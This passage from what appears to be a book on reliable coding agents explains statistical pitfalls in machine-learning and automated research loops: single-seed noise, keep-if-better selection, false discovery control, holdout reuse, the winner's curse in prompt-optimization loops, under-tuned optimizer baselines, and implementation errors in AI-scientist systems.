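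According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Card and colleagues (2020) found that many test sets in GLUE, a collection of language tasks, were too small to detect the small improvements that papers reported. Knopov and Shvai review the corresponding work on training runs rather than test questions. Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) separated the sources of variance in benchmark results and studied how that variance makes improvements harder to detect. Agarwal and colleagues (2021) urged reinforcement learning researchers who have only a few runs to report confidence intervals, computed by resampling those runs.

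Recent audits suggest that many papers still don't use such statistics. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) sampled 101 papers from 2019 to 2023. About 45% used formal statistical inference, and only one paper had none of the nine kinds of problem the audit checked for.

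*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from a 2023 conference. More than 80% claimed to beat existing methods, but only 10% of the papers on outlining structures in images and 13% of those on classifying images tested for significance. For 86% of the classification papers, the study estimated a greater than 5% probability that the claim was false. This estimate relies on an assumption about how often competing models get the same images right, which papers rarely report. It leaves out variation between training runs and starts from a neutral prior, so it would be higher if fewer than half of new methods truly beat the best existing one.

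These three audits looked for statistical tests and error estimates, which are only indirect evidence of the number of training runs. In an older audit, from 2022, Bethard examined the use of random seeds in 85 papers on language processing and found potential misuse in more than half, according to *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025). Twenty-four of the papers used a single fixed seed.

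The compute needed to train large models explains much of this. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that developers can train a model at the largest scale only once.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the bracket sequences with three model sizes and four mixtures of training text, using one run per arm for each of the 12 combinations. The ten-task average rose by at least 0.6 points in nine of them. They trained extra seeds for only one combination, the 3-billion-weight model described above. This compromise is usual in pretraining studies. Each pretraining run of the 3-billion-weight model takes about 1,136 GPU-hours, so comparing two arms with 16 runs each would take about 36,000.

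One run per arm would be enough to show the improvement in the ten-task average, because the gain of 1.8 points is about seven times the standard deviation of the baseline. The noun-list measure improved by only 0.033 on average, slightly more than the noise floor of about 0.025, so reaching 80% power would take around nine runs per arm. The noun lists matter because they are the most direct evidence Yamaguchi and colleagues have for their claim that the gains come from better retrieval of earlier text.

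Their better evidence is that the loss on noun lists fell in all 12 single-run comparisons. If each comparison were a coin flip, that would happen once in 4,096 times. Comparisons in different settings can therefore replace repeated seeds as evidence that a method tends to help, but they are much weaker evidence that it helps in one particular setting. With the data mixture from the OLMo3 project, the 3-billion-weight model's average gain over the second half of training was 0.0 points. The gain varied between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, more than twice the figure for the combination they repeated. Only more seeds could show whether the method doesn't work on that mixture or this pair of runs was unlucky.

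## What happens when many ideas are tried and the best score is kept?

A loop like autoresearch, which keeps a change only if it improves the score, compares each new run with the best score so far. That score was probably a lucky one, and the loop doesn't rerun the version that produced it before each comparison.

### Improvements from ideas that do nothing

Suppose that none of an agent's ideas has any effect. All runs then draw their scores from the same distribution, and the loop keeps a change only if its score beats every earlier score, including the baseline's. When the agent tries its k-th idea, there have been k + 1 runs, and each is equally likely to be the best so far. So the k-th idea sets a record with probability 1/(k + 1), and the expected number of accepted changes after m ideas is

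1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(m + 1)

With 100 useless ideas, the loop accepts about 4.2 changes on average (the 101st harmonic number minus one). The final recorded score is the best of 101 draws. If scores follow a bell curve, it is on average 2.5 noise floors too good, although the script is no better than it was at the start. With 1,000 useless ideas, the loop accepts about 6.5 changes and the final score is on average 3.2 noise floors too good.

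About two of the 4.2 records come in the first ten ideas, and the rest are spread over the next ninety. On a chart, this looks much like ordinary research, where the easy gains come first.

A loop that reran the incumbent for each comparison would accept about 50 of the 100 useless ideas. Comparing with the recorded score instead rejects many of these, but it also rejects good ideas. An idea with a true effect of one noise floor would beat a fresh run of the incumbent 76% of the time, but after 100 useless ideas it beats the recorded score only about 8% of the time.

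If the agent finds a large improvement, the count of lucky records starts again, because the new incumbent's single score didn't have to be lucky to beat the old best. Suppose 10 of 100 ideas bring gains much larger than the noise, and nine useless ideas follow each of them. Each group of nine produces 1.9 lucky records on average, so the loop keeps about 19 useless changes along with the 10 useful ones. A loop that makes progress can therefore keep more useless changes than a loop that makes no progress.

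### Autoresearch's acceptance record

Tan's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reproduces a chart that Karpathy published with autoresearch. The chart's title gives 83 experiments and 15 kept improvements, but the list of improvements begins with the baseline, so the agent apparently kept 14 of 82 changes. If none of the 82 had any effect, the loop would keep 4 on average, and fewer than 1 in 10,000 such loops would keep 14. In a larger run that Tan mentions, the agent kept 29 of 276 changes. It would have kept about 5 if none of them had any effect.

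So at least some of the changes helped. Tan claims in the caption that every kept change helped and that the agent was right to discard all the others, but single runs can't show that. The last kept change on the chart only altered the random seed, which does not improve the method.

The size of the total gain is better evidence than the number of kept changes. In another published session, the score fell by 0.028, from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte. Luck alone would produce a drop that large over 100 ideas only if the noise floor were about 0.011, more than 25 times what Meister and colleagues measured in their longer runs. Most of the drop is therefore probably real.

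Some evidence also comes from outside the loop. Gupta (2026) describes a longer run of roughly 700 experiments that ended with about 20 kept changes, and Fortune (2026) reports that these changes together cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. Luck in the original scores could not have caused this speedup. But the 11% is for all the changes together, and perhaps only a few of them matter.

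### Many tests and the false discovery rate

Testing each idea for significance is not enough by itself because of the multiple testing problem. Sargsyan (2025) points out in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* that if 20 useless ideas each have a 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 100 ideas, it is over 99%.

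The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 100 tests, each idea has to pass at the 0.05% level, and the chance of even one false positive stays below 5%. This is stricter than most loops need, because someone who keeps 30 changes can usually tolerate one or two that do nothing.

Statisticians therefore often control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false positives among the accepted ideas:

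false discovery rate = expected value of V / max(R, 1)

R is the number of accepted ideas, and V is the number of those that are false positives. The "max" only avoids dividing by zero when the test accepts no ideas. In the earlier example with 1,000 ideas, the test at the 5% level had a false discovery rate of about 54%.

The standard method for controlling this rate needs all the results before it can accept any idea, but a keep-if-better loop has to decide after each experiment because the next idea builds on the current script. Sargsyan uses a method called LORD, in which each test uses up some of the permitted error and each accepted idea restores some. After a run of failures, the threshold for accepting an idea becomes very strict. In Sargsyan's illustration, the second idea has a p-value of 0.048, meaning that a useless idea would do at least this well 4.8% of the time. It would pass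 the usual test, but LORD rejects it because the threshold at that point is 0.0025.

In a simulation with 2,000 ideas, testing each one at the 5% level led to a false discovery rate of 41%. Sargsyan's system kept the rate near 1%, against a target of 5%. A rate that far below the target suggests that the system also rejected real effects it could have accepted without exceeding 5%.

Sargsyan also proved in Lean that LORD controls a version of the false discovery rate. The theorem assumes that the p-values are valid and that later ones don't depend on earlier decisions. Lean can check the proof, but whether these assumptions hold depends on how researchers run the experiments. Sargsyan's design tries to satisfy the assumptions by giving each idea its own validation data, whereas autoresearch uses the same validation text for every idea.

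### Reusing one selection set

Even without a lucky training run, a script can score better than it would on other data because the validation data happen to suit it. Detecting this requires testing the script on new data.

Overfitting to the validation data doesn't build up if researchers draw fresh data for each comparison. If they reuse the same data, each accepted change becomes part of the version that later ideas are compared against, along with whatever made the change fit those particular examples. The agent also chooses its next idea after seeing the earlier results, so the list of ideas depends on the validation data too.

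One argument in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses the number of possible outcomes to bound how likely this is to produce a misleading score. An agent that has received k bits of information about the validation data can end up with at most 2ᵏ different final candidates, one for each possible sequence of answers. The final score can be misleading only if the data is misleading about at least one of these candidates. So the probability of a misleading score is at most 2ᵏ times what it would be for one candidate chosen in advance.

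For an accuracy measured on n examples, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) puts the probability that one fixed candidate's score is off by more than ε at 2e^(−2ε²n) or less. With N possible final candidates, the number of examples that guarantees an error of at most 1 percentage point with 95% probability is

n = 5,000 × ln(40N)

| What happened before the final score | Possible final candidates (N) | Examples needed |
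|---|---|---|
| Researchers chose one candidate in advance | 1 | 18,000 |
| They chose the best of 100 candidates, all fixed in advance | 100 | 41,000 |
| An agent saw 100 verdicts, of which at most 4 were "keep" | 4.1 million | 95,000 |
| An agent saw 100 verdicts of any kind | 2¹⁰⁰ | 365,000 |

Choosing from a fixed list of ideas takes about twice as many examples as a single check, and letting the agent react to 100 verdicts takes about 20 times as many as a single check. An agent that rarely gets a "keep" verdict learns less about the data, so it needs fewer examples. An agent that sees exact scores, as in autoresearch, can learn much more than one bit per experiment.

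Dwork and colleagues also designed a procedure, called Thresholdout, that limits what the analyst learns about the held-out data. It compares a candidate's average score on the training data with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the scores are close. If they differ, it returns the held-out score with some random noise added. It stops answering after a fixed number of these noisy answers. The number of candidates it can check grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided few of them overfit.

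These guarantees cover the worst case, including an analyst who is trying to exploit the data. Ordinary research is probably much safer. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) studies why the gap between validation score and true performance stays small when agents repeatedly edit a training script and check it on one validation set. As the title suggests, the explanation is related to the counting argument above. A result that takes few tokens to describe can contain little information about the quirks of one data set.

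The gap isn't always small, though. For agents working on MLE-bench, a collection of machine learning competitions, *AIRA_2* (2026) attributes it partly to using one validation set both to guide the search and to choose the final entry. Random splits of the data also contribute, because a weaker solution can score well on a favourable split and be kept.

### The winner's curse

The best of several noisy scores usually overstates how good the winner is. This is called the winner's curse. If true effects and noise both follow bell curves, the share of the winner's measured advantage over the average candidate that is real is

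shrinkage ratio = τ² / (τ² + s²)

where s is the standard deviation of the noise and τ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects. If true effects spread half as widely as the noise, the ratio is 0.25/1.25, so only a fifth of the measured advantage is real. If they spread equally widely, half of it is real. Animal breeders use the same formula to predict how much of the advantage of selected parents their offspring will inherit.

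The ratio doesn't depend on the number of candidates, but the advantage does. With τ = s/2:

| Candidates | Winner's measured advantage over the average | Real advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2s | 0.2s |
| 16 | 2.0s | 0.4s |
| 100 | 2.8s | 0.6s |

Trying more ideas still leads to a better winner, even though the exaggeration in its score grows faster than the real gain. The winner's curse is therefore a reason to distrust the winner's recorded score, but not a reason to avoid large searches.

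However, these advantages are over the average candidate, which may be worse than the incumbent. If four candidates are on average half a noise floor (0.5s) worse than the incumbent, the one with the best score will typically look 0.65s better than the incumbent but really be about 0.27s worse.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a search that showed the winner's curse. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal signals, here to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones, tried about 2,500 probe designs. Validation error dropped sharply early in the search, which the paper attributes to "climbing randomness", since some seeds happened to do well on the chosen metric. The final designs improved less on test data than the validation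 curve suggested, though the search still closed about half the gap in test error between its starting design and the best probe. Selection may not explain the whole shortfall, because the test prompts were deliberately different from the validation prompts.

The same project trained each probe design with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation loss. This helped a little, lowering test loss by an average of 0.008 (median 0.003) compared with the middle-ranked seed. Choosing a design helped much more, with the best one beating a simple linear probe by 0.039.

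Choosing the seed with the best score can be sensible when the product is the trained model, because the weights that earned that score are the ones that will be used. But the score is misleading as evidence for the design, because anyone who trains the model again with a new seed may get a lower one.

### Hu and Tang's measurements

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured these effects in loops where language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model gets its current instruction and four examples it got wrong, then writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop scores them on a small selection set and keeps the best one if it beats the current one. Every round uses the same selection set, and runs usually last 20 rounds.

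The tasks are classifying questions by the kind of answer they ask for (TREC), classifying messages from bank customers (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each run starts from a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." Hu and Tang keep another 600 questions per task out of the loop and use them to measure how good each instruction really is.

Their model splits the error in a measured gain into two parts. All four candidates share the first part because they are compared with the same incumbent on the same questions. This shared error can make all of them look good, but it doesn't affect which one wins. The second part is specific to each candidate, and only this part counts as noise in the shrinkage ratio. The total noise in a measured gain was roughly 4 to 11 points with 16 selection questions and 1 to 3 points with 256.

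In a first set of runs, they scored every candidate on the held-out questions. Early rewrites of the one-sentence instruction often helped, but after the first round only 4% to 39% of rewrites beat the current instruction, depending on the model and task. With 16 selection questions, between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured advantage over the average candidate was real. The bell-curve model's ratios were off by 0.064 on average, but this was a fairly easy test because the inputs came from the same data.

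Hu and Tang then ran a pre-registered study, which means that they fixed the design and five hypotheses in writing before the first run. The study had 336 runs, new held-out questions and new seeds. In the earlier runs, the examples of mistakes had come from the selection set, so a larger set also gave the model more information. This time they came from a separate pool, so that the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. (They finished the analysis script ten minutes after the start, when 16 runs were complete.)

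The table gives averages over eight seeds for loops that accept any measured gain.

| Task and model size | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 16 questions | Same, 256 questions | Real gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion weights | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
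| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

When the loops used 16 questions for selection, their final scores were 13 to 20 points above their held-out accuracy, compared with 1 to 5 points when they used 256. In three of the four settings, the results supported the hypothesis that a larger selection set narrows this gap. In the fourth, Banking77, the effect narrowly missed significance.

The results gave less support to the other hypotheses. Hu and Tang expected real gains to grow with the size of the selection set, which happened on TREC but not detectably on GSM8K. They also expected loops with 16 questions to make the Banking77 instruction worse, as had happened in earlier runs with three seeds. With eight seeds, the average loss was only 0.6 points and half the runs showed no loss, although scores on the selection set rose by 12.5 points. The last two hypotheses were that two stricter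 acceptance rules would each beat accepting any measured gain, but neither did over whole runs.

The excess grew over the rounds. With 16 questions, and after subtracting the chance error in the starting instruction's score, the incumbent's score was 7.6 points too high in the first three rounds and 13.6 points too high in the second half of the run. For changes accepted in the first round, the measured gains were too high by 9.1 points on average, and the model predicted 9.0. The match is this close partly because errors cancelled, since on Banking77 the measured gains were too high by 12.9 points and the model predicted 7.0.

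When changes were accepted against an incumbent that had already won on the same questions, their measured gains were too high by only 5.2 points, compared with the model's figure of 9.7 for fresh questions. This would be expected if the incumbent's lucky score was harder for later changes to beat, as in the loop of useless ideas. Hu and Tang call this effect lock-in, but they did not isolate it as the cause.

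To test whether small models and very poor starting instructions were responsible for the large excesses, Hu and Tang gave a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, a competent instruction to improve. In the four planned runs per task with 16 questions, the average reported gain was 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and did not change on Banking77. With 256 questions, the reported gains were 5.4 and 3.3 points, and held-out accuracy rose by 4.3 and 1.8.

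### Two widely used optimizers

Hu and Tang also tested two existing programs that search for better instructions. GEPA uses a language model to review failures and rewrite the instruction, then returns the candidate with the best validation score. MIPROv2 writes a set of instructions in advance and then searches among them. The GEPA paper reports accuracy on separate test sets, so Hu and Tang's results apply to the validation scores GEPA uses to choose a candidate, not to its published gains.

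After 1,000 evaluations with 16 validation questions, GEPA's validation score on TREC had risen by 38.8 points, while its held-out score had risen by 19.2. On Banking77, the validation gain was 18.8 points and the held-out gain was 1.2. On GSM8K, the validation score rose by 6.2 points while the held-out score fell by 0.9. With 256 validation questions, the validation and held-out gains differed by at most 3 points.

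The larger validation set did not lead to better programs, however. Scoring each candidate on more questions uses more of the budget, so GEPA explored far fewer candidates. Even after 2,250 evaluations, it had 9 candidates with 256 questions and 91 with 16, and the real gains on TREC were 19.0 and 18.5 points. The wider search did about as well despite its noisier scores. But the validation scores from the 16-question runs showed a gain more than twice as large as the real one.

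MIPROv2 considers a fixed set of instructions, and better measurement did help it on TREC, where it gained 11.4 points with 256 questions and 5.8 with 16. On Banking77 with 16 questions, it returned programs 1.6 points worse than the original, though their validation scores implied a 5-point gain.

### The 64-question audit

Hu and Tang compared several ways to estimate the gain a loop should report, using 151 runs with 16 selection questions. The gain measured on the selection set was too high by 10.8 points on average, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 15.5 points. Shrinking each accepted gain with a ratio estimated from the loop's own scores removed most of the average bias, but the typical error was still 10.7 points.

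The best remedy was to score the first and the latest instruction on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This audit removed the average bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points. It takes 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop uses to score candidates. The error is still large, since the average real gain was only 6.2 points. Hu and Tang estimate that reliably measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

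For loops that already used 256 selection questions, the same audit was less accurate than the selection score, with a typical error of 6.7 points compared with 4.7. The audit had no bias, but its 64 questions gave a noisier measurement than the 256 selection questions.

### From instructions to training code

Hu and Tang tested loops that edit instructions, but not loops that edit training code. Keeping the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good the chosen idea is in either kind of loop. The size of the overstatement can't be assumed to be the same, because it depends on the noise and on how much the ideas differ.

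In the instruction loops, nearly all the luck comes from the choice of questions. The models always pick the most probable token, so scoring an instruction again on the same questions gives nearly the same result. In autoresearch, much of the luck probably comes from the training run, and training again with another seed can reveal it even on the same text. Variation between training runs is noise specific to each candidate, and Hu and Tang note that adding such noise should make the winner's curse worse if the spread of true effects stays the same.

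Keeping the best score may still inflate results much less in a pretraining loop. If the loop's noise floor is 0.0004 bits per byte, picking the best of 100 useless ideas adds about 0.001 to the apparent gain, a small part of the 0.028 in the autoresearch session above. If an agent instead tunes a reinforcement learning recipe on a 30-question mathematics competition with a noise floor of 5 points, the best of 100 useless recipes would appear to gain about 12.5 points, close to what Hu and Tang found with 16 questions.

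The shrinkage ratio probably also falls during a session. The remaining improvements get smaller as the script becomes better tuned, but there is no particular reason to expect the noise floor to shrink with them. Training the original and final scripts again with new seeds and scoring both on unused text would be the counterpart of the 64-question audit. This would give an unbiased estimate of the total gain, but not of each change's contribution.

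## Does a run test the idea, or its implementation and tuning?

Suppose researchers retrain both scripts in the batch-size example with many new seeds, score them on unused text, and find that the new one still wins. Luck no longer explains the difference, but the batch size may not explain it either. Each run tests one piece of code with one set of settings, so over many runs

average measured gain = the idea's gain + the baseline's handicap − the candidate's handicap

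The idea's gain is the difference between the two versions when both have correct code and well-chosen settings. A version's handicap is whatever it loses through faulty code or poor settings. The measured difference between the versions combines the idea's gain with both handicaps. More seeds make the estimate of this total more precise, but they don't separate the three terms. If halving the batch size improves the result by 0.003 bits per byte, but failing to adjust the learning rate to match worsens it by 0.004, the new script will lose by 0.001 on average, however often researchers run it.

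### Good ideas that fail

Implementation faults are most obvious when they end a run early. *DeepScientist* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generated about 5,000 research ideas for three tasks, including detecting AI-written text. The system tested about 1,100 of them, and 21 led to improvements on existing methods. Experts examined a sample of 300 failed trials. About 60% had ended early because of implementation errors, and nearly all the others either failed to improve the score or made it worse.

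If the sample is typical, only about 430 of the failed ideas got a working test. The success rate among ideas with a working test would then be about 5%, rather than the 2% calculated from the raw counts. The other 650 or so failures would not be evidence against the ideas.

Other systems had similar trouble. In *CodeScientist*, Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) report that 41% of their system's 250 experiments ran to completion. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) reports that coding errors kept five of twelve ideas from ever running. These systems used models from 2025 or earlier, so such failures are probably rarer now. They also depend on which model writes the code. In one experiment, a model's ideas ran successfully 84% of the time when it wrote the code itself and 42% when another model did.

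Code that runs but doesn't do what the idea requires is worse than code that crashes, because a crash shows up in the log, while a poor score looks like the result of a fair test. Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried four times to have AI agents produce a research paper, and three of the attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. They list "implementation drift" as a recurring problem, where the code departs from the planned method under pressure to get it running. A loop that keeps only changes that improve the score will discard an idea that failed this way along with the useless ones, and an agent may even respond to a few negative runs by abandoning a method known to work.

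Correct code can still fail with the wrong settings. This can happen with optimizers, the rules that turn a model's errors on each batch into changes to its weights. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared the usual optimizer, AdamW, with ten others in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They found that the best value for weight decay, a setting that steadily pulls the weights toward zero, was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, so researchers who tried Lion with AdamW's value would underestimate it. This kind of error is likely in a long automated session. By the time an agent tries a new idea, dozens of accepted changes may have tuned the settings to the existing method, and the new idea gets one run with those settings.

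A failed attempt to prove a statement is as inconclusive as a failed experiment, but a proof of the negation shows that the statement is false. No single experiment can show that an idea would fail with every implementation and setting.

### Judging ideas without running them

Since a failed run is so ambiguous, one could instead ask experts to judge the idea itself. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how reliable such judgments are. In an earlier study, experts had rated proposals for new ways of prompting language models, some written by researchers and the others by an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

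For the new study, 43 experts each carried out one proposal. Humans had written 19 of the proposals and AI had written 24. The experts named their preferred topics, then received a random proposal from those topics without learning who had written it. They spent 103 hours on average and could change experimental details but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers rated the resulting papers and code, also without knowing the source of the idea.

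| Average rating (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The ratings of AI ideas fell significantly more than those of human ideas on all four measures. Human ideas ended up with higher ratings on all four, but with only 43 ideas, those differences were not significant. Three of the differences become significant if each of the 181 reviews is treated as a separate data point, but that is hard to justify because each project had four or five reviews.

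Much of the fall seems to come from reviewers having more information after execution. Those who read only the proposals often assumed the method would work, while those who read the finished projects could see the results. The later reviewers also noticed missing baselines and heavy computing requirements that the earlier ones had almost entirely overlooked. For most measures, an idea's rating before execution was only weakly correlated with its rating afterwards.

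Random assignment makes it unlikely that the AI ideas got worse researchers, and reviewers rated the two groups almost equally for code quality and faithfulness to the proposal. But only one person carried out each idea, so the rating of any single idea still depends on both the idea and its execution. The study also covers only prompting, which involves much less tuning than training a model does.

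Judging ideas in advance can still help filter them. In DeepScientist, a language model rated the ideas and the system tested the most promising ones, 1% to 3% of which succeeded. When Weng and colleagues tested 100 randomly chosen ideas for each of three tasks, almost none succeeded. At the filtered ideas' overall success rate, about six of those 300 would have succeeded.

### Fifty settings against one

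Poor settings for the baseline can also make a useless idea look good. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, warns that extensively tuning only the new method biases the comparison in its favor, while running it with AdamW's settings may put it at a disadvantage.

Suppose a new method is exactly as good as the baseline. Its developers run it once at each of 50 settings and report the best score. They run the baseline once, at a typical setting. If the settings' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.002 bits per byte and the noise floor is 0.001, the 50 measured scores have a standard deviation of √(0.002² + 0.001²), or about 0.0022. The best of 50 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.25 standard deviations better than the mean.

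| Comparison | New method's average apparent gain |
|---|---|
| Best of 50 scores against one baseline score | 0.0050 |
| The same two settings, both retrained with many new seeds | 0.0040 |
| Best of 50 scores for each method | 0 |

A fifth of the apparent gain is luck, and retraining removes it. The other four fifths survive any number of new seeds, and new text too, because the chosen setting really is better than the baseline's. But the baseline would have gained just as much from the same search, so none of the improvement is due to the new method. (A single comparison of two best-of-50 scores would still vary around zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.0015.)

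Putting more effort into one proof than another can't make a proof checker accept a bad proof. Lean checks each proof without comparing it with others, and a proof that a program finds on its 50th attempt is as good as one it finds on the first.

### What remained of the optimizers' speedups

Developers often claim that their new optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues suspected that poorly tuned baselines explained much of the claimed speedup. At least seven earlier papers had used a training recipe based on GPT-3's. Raising only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with about 100 million weights, so tuning alone could produce as large a speedup as most of those claimed for new optimizers.

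To make the comparison fair, they tuned every optimizer the same way. They varied one setting at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. This is also a keep-if-better loop, but it requires a minimum gain and is applied to the baseline too. They then measured speedup in training tokens. If AdamW needs 14 billion tokens to reach a loss that another optimizer reaches after 10 billion, the other optimizer's speedup is 1.4.

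After equal tuning, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones, which treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of updating each weight separately, were about 1.3 times as fast on models with up to 520 million weights, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At that larger size, they showed no benefit on standard tests. AdamW averaged 67.2% over ten tasks, and Muon, one of the matrix-based optimizers, averaged 67.0%.

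The decline with model size may be partly due to tuning. Fully tuning the largest models takes too much compute, so Wen and colleagues predicted the settings for those models from smaller ones. They checked the prediction with a full search at 1.2 billion weights, but only for AdamW. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) derived separate rules for how each optimizer's learning rate should change with model size, and reduced weight decay as the models got wider. With these rules, Muon and two other matrix-based optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. When they kept the settings constant, the advantage quickly disappeared.

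They also explain that small tuning errors matter so much because loss falls very slowly as compute grows, roughly in proportion to compute to the power −0.05 by the lowest estimates they cite. At that rate, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 40% in estimated compute. For the larger models, Qiu and colleagues checked that doubling or halving the settings didn't help any of the four optimizers. This tests Muon's settings more directly than Wen and colleagues did. So there is strong evidence that poor baselines inflated the original claims, but much weaker evidence that the remaining advantage shrinks with model size.

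Two careful comparisons can rank optimizers differently. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also tuned its optimizers extensively, but it ranked two others above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference largely to batch size, since the other paper did most of its tuning with much smaller batches.

The same problem affects fine-tuning. LoRA, a popular method, trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and researchers have proposed many improved versions. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, looked at 64 earlier studies of these versions and found that 46 used a fixed learning rate. They then tuned the original method and nine of the newer versions. The best learning rates differed by as much as a factor of ten, but the best scores were within 1% to 2% of each other.

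### Faulty baselines, leaked answers and extra compute

A bug that weakens a baseline makes every method compared with it look better. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examines five methods that mix imitation of worked solutions with reinforcement learning. Their developers had reported better results than the standard approach, which does the imitation first and the reinforcement learning second. But a bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, had silently dropped part of the data from each update to the baseline model, and a second bug had weighted some of the errors incorrectly. With both bugs fixed, the standard approach beat all five methods on the kind of mathematics problems used in training. Several other training tools rely on DeepSpeed, so an independent team could have repeated the comparison with one of them and made the same mistake.

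The fault can be less obvious than a bug in the training step. According to Wen and colleagues, the developers of the optimizer Sophia tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but their code didn't fully shuffle the training data, which greatly lowered AdamW's best learning rate. With proper shuffling, Sophia had no significant advantage over AdamW on models with fewer than 500 million weights.

Sometimes the baseline is fine and only its score is wrong. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu analyzed seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found that most had substantially underreported the model's score before training. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored worse than the starting model did when tested correctly. Sakana's AI Scientist, an automated research system, didn't rerun its baseline when it tested a shortcut for evaluating models, and the shortcut appeared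 to outperform the full procedure. By design the shortcut can only save energy, so the result had to be an error, but few experiments have a theoretical limit that would expose one.

Leaked test data can raise scores without improving the ability the test is supposed to measure. König and colleagues would class this as a problem of construct validity, which is whether the measured outcome matches the research question. Several studies had reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, got better at MATH-500 even when reinforcement learning rewarded its answers at random. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave the model the first 60% of each problem's text. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It could also complete 20% of the problems from the 2024 AIME competition in this way, but none from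 2025.

So the model had almost certainly seen many of the test problems. Wu and colleagues then trained it on newly generated long calculations, where correct rewards led to steady gains and random rewards did not. This fits their explanation that random rewards only helped the model recall memorized answers, but doesn't prove it, because long calculations are a different kind of task from competition problems. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from adapting to the prompt format, since the untrained model already did much better without its official chat format. Repeating the original experiment with new seeds would not have revealed either problem. Memorization doesn't cause the same problem for mathematical proofs, because a memorized proof is still valid.

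A change can also score better because it uses more compute. Autoresearch largely prevents this by limiting wall-clock training time, but many comparisons count only training tokens. Wen and colleagues counted only tokens because good implementations of the matrix-based optimizers add less than 10% to the computation per step. A 10% overhead is small next to a 1.4x speedup, but it would cancel a 1.1x speedup. Qiu and colleagues also left out the optimizer's own computation.

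### Thirteen rejected discoveries

CodeScientist shows how often such faults go undetected when an AI system does the research. A person chose 50 of the system's roughly 2,000 ideas, most of them about AI agents in simulated environments. The system wrote and ran the code for each idea five times. It reported 19 discoveries, each from an idea that had looked interesting in at least one of the five attempts.

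Three outside researchers read the system's papers, and a majority found 13 of the 19 discoveries at least minimally sound and novel. One of the study's authors then read the code and logs for those 13 and tried to replicate the results with more samples. Only six passed this review.

Jansen and colleagues give reasons for all 13 rejections. In six cases the baseline or the model was too simple; for example, the system compared an elaborate agent with one that acted at random. Only three were rejected because the effect disappeared with more samples. Two experiments had major implementation errors, one report had too little detail to assess, and one idea had no clear purpose.

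One of the implementation errors was in an agent that supposedly made better decisions by building a map of facts about its surroundings and consulting it. The code built the map, but the agent never used it and picked its actions at random. Two of the three outside reviewers had rated the experiment sound, because nothing in the paper revealed the fault. The programs averaged about 500 lines, and Jansen and colleagues note that the faulty code may be only a line or a few lines long.

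Writing the code five times makes it less likely that one coding accident decides the result, but a weak baseline in the plan will appear in all five versions. Accepting an idea because one of five attempts looked interesting also gives each idea five chances to pass by luck. The reviewers checked only the 19 reported discoveries, so nobody knows how many of the other 31 ideas were good but failed because of their code.

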